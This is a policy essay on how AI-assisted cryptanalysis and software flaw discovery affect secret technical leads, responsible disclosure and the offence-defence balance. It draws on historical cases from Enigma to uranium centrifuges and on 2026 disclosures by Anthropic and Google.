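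This is good evidence that a few able people could work out a crude design by 1967, when the most important secret of 1945, that a bomb was possible, had been public for 22 years. It is weaker evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, because nobody built the bomb and the physicists never had to cast plutonium or find out why a part kept cracking. They also had computing support, and Livermore rated them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

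According to the records, a reactor and processing plants that could supply material for five to ten bombs a year would have cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. At $50,000 per person-year, a generous guess for the time, the three person-years of design work cost $150,000, or 0.25% of the cost of the plants. An AI system that produced the same design for free would have saved almost none of the total.

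### Centrifuges that small programmes could build

Gas centrifuges then lowered the cost of production. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, which separates them from the lighter ones that a bomb needs. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), the United States led in the technology at first but dropped it during the Manhattan Project. American intelligence later learned that Soviet engineers had made centrifuges work.

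The knowledge behind the Soviet lead left the country with one man, Gernot Zippe. Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviets had taken prisoner, helped to develop a much simpler centrifuge there and was later allowed to go home. The United States recruited him in 1958 to reproduce it. According to Kemp's account, relayed in a National Security Archive briefing, an American team of no more than 15 people then mastered the Soviet design in 15 months.

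*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the plant, which would fit in a school cafeteria. Earlier enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit.

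Livermore's $60 million is roughly $440 million in 2014 dollars, or $44 million to $88 million for each bomb produced per year. The centrifuge plant is only about two to four times cheaper for the same output. But the smallest useful centrifuge plant costs about a twentieth of Livermore's figure, which matters more to a small state that wants one or two bombs. Design also becomes a larger share of the cost. The design work in the Nth Country Experiment, adjusted for inflation, would be about 5% of the combined cost of the design and a centrifuge plant, compared with a quarter of 1% using Livermore's figure.

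Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical resources. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme competently, which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed to do.

Some of the best-known cases fit his argument less well because they relied on outside help. Pakistan used designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan stole in the Netherlands, and *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology's path from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Even a technology that is cheap and easy by the standards of a nuclear programme can take many years to develop. Iran bought designs from Khan's network in 1987 and announced its first enriched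 uranium from a chain of centrifuges only in 2006.

Most of the countries that built centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never made a nuclear bomb. Kemp thinks they were content to have the option of making one and didn't want to damage their ties with other countries. Predicting that easier discovery will spread a weapon therefore requires explaining who would want it, as well as who could build it.

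### How the leads ended

| Case | What became known or cheaper | Who had it first | How long the lead lasted | Use during the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombe | Testing guesses about Enigma settings | Britain, building on Polish work | About 5 years, with gaps | Heavy, throughout the war |
| Differential cryptanalysis | A general attack on ciphers | IBM and the NSA | 16 years | Strengthened DES; any use against foreign ciphers is unknown |
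| Public-key cryptography | Secure messages without a shared secret | GCHQ | 6 years for the idea, about 3 for a practical method | Almost none |
| RSA-129 | Factoring a 129-digit number | Public researchers, as far as anyone knows | No known lead | None known |
| DES machine | Trying every DES key | Unknown; EFF built the first public machine | Unknown | Unknown |
| Atomic bomb | A working weapon | United States | 4 years | Two bombs in 1945, then deterrence |
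| Nth Country Experiment | A crude bomb design from open sources | United States, in 1945 | 22 years until the experiment ended, though four other countries had tested bombs by then | The design stayed on paper |
| Gas centrifuge | Enriching uranium | Soviet Union, for the simple design | Less than 10 years | Supplied the Soviet nuclear programme |

GCHQ's secret lead in public-key cryptography, counted from Ellis's paper, lasted longer than the United States' nuclear monopoly, but GCHQ got almost nothing from it. Bletchley's lead was worth far more because thousands of people were ready to turn each broken cipher setting into intelligence the same day.

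Academics ended both of the long cryptographic leads by rediscovering the secrets themselves. They could do this without spies because the problems were public and more people had started to work on them. Fuchs, Zippe and Khan carried the nuclear secrets across borders, but the recipients still needed months or years to use them. That fits the view that cryptographic ideas need little further work once someone has had them, whereas weapons also depend on know-how and production.

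These cases probably make secret leads look shorter than they are, because the table can't include a lead that is still secret. If an agency found a faster way to factor large numbers in 1990 and told nobody, that lead would be missing.

### One model, many fields

AI could greatly shorten secret technical leads if it helps rivals catch up faster. The leads may be shorter still if rivals use similar models, because a follower is then more likely to have the same ideas as the leader.

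But every lead in the table was confined to one field. A Bombe could only test Enigma settings, and even the addition of a fourth wheel required new machines. Differential cryptanalysis did not help with factoring or uranium enrichment. By contrast, Anthropic has already used its models on both ciphers and enzymes, and a state with the best model could search for weaknesses in radar, codes and missile fuel in the same week.

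A stream of short leads can add up to a lasting one. If a leader makes one useful discovery a month, in any field, and keeps each secret for four months, it will hold about four secret leads at any time. A leader that makes one discovery every 20 years and keeps each secret for 16 years will hold fewer than one on average. But the faster leader could lose its whole stream at once, for instance if a rival stole the AI model behind it, whereas the Soviet spies who obtained the bomb design learned nothing about American ciphers from it.

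Using the discoveries would still take separate work in each field. Bletchley needed months to build its first Bombe and years to build enough of them. A four-month lead would have ended before the first machine was ready. So the leader would benefit mainly from discoveries it could use almost immediately, such as a program that decrypts messages it has already intercepted.

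## Whether dangerous findings can be held back

A state that wants to exploit a secret has a reason to guard it, but someone who finds a dangerous flaw and doesn't want to exploit it faces a harder choice. The results of dual-use research can be used for good or harm, so publishing them helps people with either aim. A cipher's users won't know to replace it until they learn it is weak, but publishing the weakness to warn them also shows thieves what to attack.

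Deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding is easier when the problem can be fixed quickly. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, so the finder can tell the company first and the public later. Nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly, and replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and satellites takes years. In those cases the finder has to consider how long the finding would stay secret.

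### What a hint is worth

Announcing a discovery can help a rival a great deal, even if the details are withheld.

In the earlier blind-spot example, a model can never solve nine problems in ten and has a 1% chance per attempt of solving the tenth. A rival that uses the model on a long list of ciphers, without knowing which ones it can break, succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts. At $100 an attempt, each success costs $100,000. If the rival learns that a similar model has broken a particular cipher, it can direct every attempt at that cipher and expect to pay $10,000 to break it.

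The hint also gives the rival a reason to keep trying. After 300 failures on one cipher, a rival with no hint should estimate about a half-percent chance that its model can break the cipher, and would sensibly move on. A rival that knows an answer is within reach can conclude that it has been unlucky and keep going.

Withholding research can itself reveal that the research is important. American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists were no longer publishing in the journals, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

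Withholding has sometimes worked, though. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard withheld their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project, but it was a good secret to keep because the Germans had no reason to suspect they were wrong about graphite.

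### Laws that keep ideas secret

Under the United States' Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government tested this rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print his article. A federal judge blocked publication in March. By suing, officials had in effect confirmed that Morland was on the right track, and other amateurs started looking. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by one of them, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information, so the injunction had delayed its release by about six months.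 The government dropped its case and the magazine published the article, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to publish or discuss an invention described in a patent application. Around 6,000 of these secrecy orders have been in force in recent years. They work reasonably well for a company that builds radar and depends on government contracts, but they don't cover an academic who posts a paper without seeking a patent, or anyone working abroad. In 1978 the government imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent a cipher device, and withdrew it within months after protests.

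### Asking researchers to hold back

That order came during a wider dispute between the NSA and academic cryptographers. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society in a letter that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break arms export law. Martin Hellman, who had just published the idea of public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie, presented the Stanford results anyway.

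The two sides settled on a voluntary system in 1981. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material. It seldom did, and researchers could refuse. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review avoided a fight over censorship, but it could not prevent publication once someone outside the agreement had a copy.

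Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. Flu researchers then paused such experiments for a year. But Fouchier had already described his result at a conference, so the board could hold back only the details. Officials also had no workable way to send those details only to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board changed its mind, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared in full within three months.

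American policy has since moved towards reviewing dangerous experiments before they begin, which makes sense given how badly the attempt to edit finished papers went. A 2024 policy required universities and funding agencies to assess the riskiest work in advance. In May 2025, as it was about to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The suspension was to last at least until the White House replaced the 2024 policy. The order allowed 120 days for that, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Control over funding is powerful in biology because the work needs an expensive laboratory, but it would do much less to stop someone searching for a flaw in a cipher on rented computers.

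### HAWK: telling the designers first

The HAWK disclosure went smoothly. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, consulted academics to confirm it, and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. On 28 July, Anthropic published its paper and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Anthropic had an easy case. Nobody used HAWK, so no users needed protection while the designers checked the mathematics, and there was one obvious group to tell. The secret would have been hard to keep for long because, according to The Hacker News, an earlier public paper had already laid the groundwork for the attack. NIST had also advanced HAWK to the third round of its competition only in May, which gave other cryptographers a new reason to study it. Each week of delay risked wasting their time on a scheme about to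 leave the competition, but a month or two was a reasonable delay for a careful check.

### Two weeks in November

Anthropic followed much the same steps with its lattice results, but this time news of them began to leak. The company shared its drafts with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider. NPR reports that other researchers heard about the results after a mid-November workshop on lattices at MIT.

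The story then grew in public:

- **26 November:** *Nature* published an article speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough, according to Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*.
- **27 November:** Scott Aaronson, a well-known quantum computing researcher, wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) relates.
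- **28 November:** The Guardian reported the rumours. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase said they centred on a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).
- **29 November:** Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) counted more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then said that the group was independent and that he hadn't meant to announce anything.
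- **30 November:** Anthropic published the papers and the review group released its assessment.

Anthropic had a theoretical attack on structured lattices, not the rumoured way to factor numbers, so a rival who believed the rumours would have searched in the wrong place. But better clues were available. IT之家's *松口气：21 位顶尖专家评估 Anthropic 量子加密研究* (2026) lists the fields of the group's 21 members, eight of whom work on lattices. By the Monday, before the papers came out, people online were discussing lattices as the likely subject.

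A rival gained little from those clues, because publication followed within hours. Most of the harm fell on the public. According to The Block, Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to assure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. Knodel notes the irony that a group formed to give calm advice set off more speculation by announcing its existence.

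Anthropic could have said on 26 November that the result concerned lattices and threatened no system in use. That would have greatly reduced the alarm but told rivals where to look a few days early. Such a disclosure looks worthwhile here because the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody can build. It would be much harder to justify for an attack that runs on a laptop.

Some findings may still be secret. On 2 December, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's work. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods that it had never approved for those networks. The NSA didn't say in its guidance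 that anyone had broken these methods, but readers who suspect a secret break can use the list to decide where to look.

### Google's proof without the circuit

Google tried to warn the public about a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography without revealing the method. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's traffic, and a large quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) announced a design for the attack that needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate, and could find a key in about nine minutes.

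Craig Gidney, one of the paper's co-authors, had found the main improvement around June 2025. He recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that he meant to publish it as usual until others questioned whether that was wise. If quantum computers arrive within a few years, some companies won't have changed their cryptography in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

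The compromise was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a claim is true without telling them why. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers published a digital fingerprint of their secret circuit, the list of operations for adding two points on the curve. This committed them to one particular circuit.
2. A public program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,000 random-looking test problems, so the researchers couldn't pick easy ones.
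3. The program ran the circuit on those problems, checked the answers and confirmed the circuit's size.
4. The researchers published a short cryptographic proof that the program had run correctly. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

Adding points takes more resources than any other part of the attack, so outsiders can use that figure to estimate the resources needed for the whole attack. Defenders got the number they needed for planning. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google also consulted the US government, and urge other teams to do the same.

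Google published the proof at the end of March. Within days, a cryptographer in the mailing-list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) called the figures "not so surprising" and guessed that they came from optimisations like those in earlier published work. On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof with even better figures, exploiting bugs in Google's checking program. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Google fixed the bugs and that its scientific claims stood. If Google had published the circuit, though, anyone could have counted the operations directly.

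The secret was effectively out on 1 June, when Schrottenloher (2026) published a complete design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's design but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. In July, a team with Chinese state research funding published its own space-saving circuit in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026).

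*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than 100 people working with AI agents competed to shrink the same calculation, sharing every improvement that passed an automatic check. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion. The contest set a slightly easier task, but a version adapted for the full attack still scored about a third below Google's figure.

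Gidney's improvement stayed secret for most of a year before Google announced that it existed, and for two months afterwards. The announcement was only partly responsible for ending the secrecy, because Gidney's team had explained a key trick four months earlier in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, which Schrottenloher had read. Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year. He thinks that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough for them to find it. Criminals or spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now favours open publication.

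Justin Drake, who co-wrote both the Google paper and the contest paper, expects the opposite. In *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, he predicts that researchers will keep the best algorithms to themselves from now on. He says a blackout in academic publications would be a "tell-tale sign", much as Flyorov inferred secret research from missing publications in 1942.

### How often two people find the same flaw

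Keeping a finding secret is worthwhile only while others are unlikely to discover it. The best data on how likely that is come from software, where two studies from 2017 reached rather different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws unknown to the maker) that a private group had kept secret for years. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a typical year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library, and estimated that two or more people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

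The gap is smaller than it looks because the studies measured different things. The private group wanted flaws that would last, so it presumably favoured obscure ones. Herr, Schneier and Morris used reports to software makers, which include many flaws that common testing tools easily find. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't count flaws that a foreign agency had found and kept secret, so the true rate for their stockpile is probably higher than 5.7%.

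The rate matters most when repairs are slow. If it stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw before the repair is finished is:

| Rediscovery rate per year | Repair takes 3 months | Repair takes 1 year | Repair takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 1.5% | 5.7% | 25% |
| 20% (upper figure in *Taking Stock*) | 5.4% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% (invented) | 44% | 90% | over 99.9% |

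At either measured rate, someone who finds a flaw can safely give the software company three months to fix it. Even at the lower rate, an attempt to keep the flaw secret for five years has a one in four chance of failing.

### When everyone runs a similar model

Both studies describe people, who differ in training, tools and habits. If many groups use similar AI models, one model finding a flaw is strong evidence that another can find it.

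In the blind-spot example, if a model has already broken a cipher, 1,000 fresh attempts by the same model have a more than 99.9% chance of breaking it again, compared with about 10% for a random cipher, because the first success proves that the cipher isn't in a blind spot. The break then stays secret only if nobody else tries that cipher. If 20 groups have such a model and each has a 5% chance of trying the cipher in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, more than ten times the rate that Ablon and Bogart measured.

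The overlap between models on CryptanalysisBench, such as the SpoC flaw that two of them found independently, gives some support for this, though part of the overlap may reflect easy targets or attacks the models remembered from training.

The risk of rediscovery also changes over time if the discoverer has a better model than anyone else. Unless a human expert finds the flaw, the secret is quite safe until rivals' models catch up. After that, rivals could find the flaw within weeks, so the discoverer should get it fixed before then.

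### Restricting the model

A developer can also restrict access to the tool used to make discoveries, which reduces the number of groups searching. If only two groups in the previous example have a capable model, the yearly chance that at least one of them tries the cipher falls from 64% to about 10%.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, the model that found the HAWK attack, closed to the public. It was still closed when the company announced the result, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The model had also found many software flaws. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99% of them were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. A general release would have let anyone use the model to look for the same flaws before the software's developers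 had fixed them.

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to the hidden details. These allow the company to prove later what it knew on that date, without revealing anything until then. Unlike Google's proof, a commitment doesn't show that the flaw is real.

Restricted access works best when repairs are quick. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on hacking tests. That is long enough to patch a browser but far too short to replace public-key cryptography. A presidential order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems against quantum computers, and until 2035 to finish.

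Restrictions also keep out people who would find flaws in order to fix them. Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer and member of the review group, called on AI companies in November to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to use them. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that he also wants companies to publish failed attacks, because uncertainty about what AI can break might push people to abandon sound schemes. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said it was releasing "the most impactful" papers and proofs, which is less than Peikert asked for.

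Giving vetted outside experts access seems better than either extreme. It would let more people work on defence while the strongest models remain scarce. But somebody has to choose the experts, and an AI company may not be the right judge of which country's cryptographers deserve to see a weakness first.

### Building the protection first

If dangerous findings can't stay secret for long, another option is to have protection in place before they arrive. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, argues that governments and funders should try to change the order in which technologies appear, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Those that reduce risk include technologies that make a risky technology safer, defences against its misuse, and less dangerous substitutes.

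Suppose an attack will become practical in five years and the defence will take eight. To prevent any harm, the attack would have to stay secret for the three years in between. If extra funding brings the defence forward by two years and restraint delays the attack by one, the gap closes and secrecy is no longer needed. The switch to post-quantum cryptography follows this logic, since NIST published its first standards in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old schemes.

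One objection is that people can't always tell which technologies protect. Missile interceptors, which look purely defensive, may make a state more willing to strike first because it can stop retaliation. Funders can more safely speed up vaccines and better ciphers, which are hard to use against anyone. Competition is another obstacle, because a state that delays its own offensive research can't easily check that its rivals have done the same. Speeding up defence is therefore much more realistic than slowing down attack.

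The events of 2026 raise another difficulty, because HAWK and the lattice standards were themselves meant as defences. Designers can't trust a new defence until capable people have tried hard to break it, so anyone who wants safe ciphers sooner has to fund more attacks on them. Knodel reports that Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer in the review group, wants "considerable resources" spent both on attacking today's assumptions and on finding sturdier ones.

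In case some protection fails anyway, the review group also recommends combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems that can quickly swap one scheme for another. The group accepts that the more varied standards it wants from NIST may be less efficient, according to Free Press Journal. If so, users would have to accept larger keys and slower connections in everyday use to guard against a break that may never happen.

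## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from cheaper discovery

Defenders can search a design before attackers have seen it. A software company can run an AI model over each new version of a program and fix the flaws it finds before release. The company has the source code, which attackers often lack, and one fix protects every user who installs it. The HAWK search similarly exposed a weakness before the scheme was in use. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that the attack affected no deployed system. A separate team also attacked HAWK with GPT-5.6 by a different mathematical route, so the weakness would probably have come out soon anyway, and it was far better to find it before anyone relied on the scheme.

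Attackers need much less from a search than defenders do. If a program has 100 flaws, its maker has to repair all of them, while an attacker may need only one. Repairs also take time to reach users. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners hadn't installed the repair.

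Strategists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much attackers and defenders each have to invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use it for the damage attacks cause or the incentive to attack. These can move in different directions, since break-ins could become more common but less harmful. The models below deal only with the chance that an attack succeeds.

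### When both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It uses contest success functions, which calculate the attacker's chance of success from the two sides' investments. In its simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

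A stripped-down version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has *n* flaws that are equally hard to find. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, the defender finds each one with probability *d*, and the defender repairs everything it finds. If the two searches are independent, the attacker ends up with an average of

*n* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

usable flaws, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*n*. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

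| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When both sides find few flaws, most of those the attacker finds are new to the defender. As both find more, the defender will have already repaired a growing share of the attacker's finds, and almost all of them once both sides find nearly every flaw. But the attacker's odds don't fall much until the defender is very close to finding everything. If both sides find 90% of the flaws, the attacker has as many unrepaired flaws to use as if both had found 10%.

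Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find 1% of them today, and every extra hour of searching has the same chance of finding any given flaw that remains. If AI lets both sides search 100 times as much for the same money, each finds about 63%, and the attacker has about 23 flaws that the defender has missed, instead of one. If both can search 1,000 times as much, each finds more than 99.99%, and the attacker has only about a 0.4% chance of holding even one such flaw. The same technology can therefore hurt defenders at one price and help them at a tenth of that price. Nobody knows how many flaws real programs contain, or therefore which of these cases applies to them.

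Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently is probably too pessimistic for the defender. If both use the same model, they will find mostly the same flaws. This overlap makes a dangerous finding hard to keep secret, but it also helps a defender who searches first, because the defender will already have repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds. The protection weakens once the attacker gets a better model or hires an expert who notices what the model misses.

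The assumption that defenders repair everything is much too optimistic. In the last row of the table, if the defender repairs only 90% of what it finds, about ten flaws stay open and the attacker finds practically all of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations that adopt new defences late, also argues that the favourable result depends on companies investing in defence. A small hospital that spends nothing on defence faces attackers who find flaws more easily, but gets no better at finding and repairing them itself.

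A single flaw may also be less useful than in the model, because a well-run network has several layers of protection and someone watching for intruders. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) measures the defender's speed advantage by multiplying the rate of detection by the time an attacker needs to get past one defence. In a simple version with ten defences, if defenders typically detect an intruder twice as fast as the intruder can get past a defence, the chance of getting past all ten is (1/3)^10, or one in 59,049. If AI speeds up the attacker until the two are equally fast, the chance rises to (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, which is as bad for the defender as facing 58 times as many attacks. Six more defences would cancel out the attacker's gain.

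Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for example by limiting the speed of large transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms, so a faster AI won't always help them.

### What AI has found in software

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, seven automated systems had to find and repair flaws that DARPA had planted in copies of widely used open-source programs. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, by DARPA's revised count, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the programs and produced repairs for 11 of them.

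In DARPA's competition, each task cost about $152 on average, and repairs took an average of 45 minutes. An ordinary company probably won't find flaws at that price, because DARPA had planted flaws for the systems to find. The best single system found 43 of the planted flaws, while all seven together found 54. A defender who relies on one system may therefore miss quite a few flaws that an attacker could find with a different one.

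In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in real software, found one in a development version of SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. By August 2025, Google had announced 20 more findings in open-source software. It also said Big Sleep had helped stop criminals from using another SQLite flaw that only they had known about. Google hasn't published how much it costs to find each flaw.

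Anthropic gave more detail on cost when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars each. One was a 27-year-old flaw, and the run that found it cost less than $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the price of the whole search is the fairer figure.

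Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Outsiders couldn't check the total at the time because Anthropic had to keep most details secret until the flaws were fixed.

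### The repair backlog

Nearly all of those flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model, partly because many of the reports were recent. But the backlog also shows that a search can find flaws faster than people can deal with them, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and persuade users to install it.

Suppose a search finds 2,000 flaws in a large program and its developers can repair 20 a week. Repairing them all would take almost two years. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months on hacking tests. With that head start, the developers could repair about 350 to 600 flaws. To finish within four months, they would have to repair about 115 a week. The flaw count and repair rate are invented, but at a few hundred dollars per finding, paying for the search is clearly easier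 than repairing the flaws.

A well-funded team can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla said in April 2026 that a single new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Browsers update themselves, so most users get the fixes within weeks. This is the best evidence so far that a defender might reach the lower rows of the table.

Volunteer projects have a much harder time. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026. Fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, and many of the rest were AI-generated nonsense. Easier discovery hurts such a project unless the people running the search also check the results and offer a fix.

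DARPA's contest suggests that AI can write some of those repairs, but AI can't do much for a machine whose owner never installs updates, or for a device whose maker has gone out of business. Releasing a repair may put those owners in more danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw is.

### Cryptography has few flaws and slow repairs

A cipher is much smaller than an operating system, so it may have only one flaw that matters, or none. In the model, if there is one flaw and both sides put in equal effort, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it never exceeds 25%. But the model assumes that defenders can fix a flaw as soon as they find it, and replacing a public-key standard takes years.

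Replacement also can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. An intelligence agency can store encrypted traffic that it can't read and wait for a better attack or a quantum computer, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested a simple test. If switching to new cryptography takes *m* years and the data must stay secret for *s* years after that, there is a problem whenever

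*m* + *s* > *t*

where *t* is the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography. For medical records that must stay secret for 30 years and a switch that takes five, *t* has to be at least 35. Few cryptographers would promise that for RSA. For a password that changes every month, the same five-year switch is fine as long as the attack is a little more than five years away.

### The government statements of December 2026

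Recorded traffic also helps explain two American statements that seemed to contradict each other. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director jointly said that AI companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA said separately that those discoveries, together with quantum computing, were "a significant threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thinks the joint statement was about whether anyone can break well-implemented encryption now, while the NSA was worried about traffic that adversaries are collecting to decrypt later.

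The agencies said they expected these AI abilities to spread to criminals and foreign adversaries, but they did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but couldn't yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare and seven other large technology companies publicly backed the government's advice.

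Outsiders can't tell whether the secret findings are worse than the published ones, but Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's advice left the agency's lattice-based standards unchanged. The NSA would be unlikely to keep those standards if it knew of a practical attack on them. For systems that can't switch to them yet, it suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. This can only be a temporary measure, because a longer RSA key helps against better attacks run on ordinary computers but adds little protection against a large quantum computer.

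On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up the switch to them "aggressively", starting with their most critical systems, and said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI can now do.

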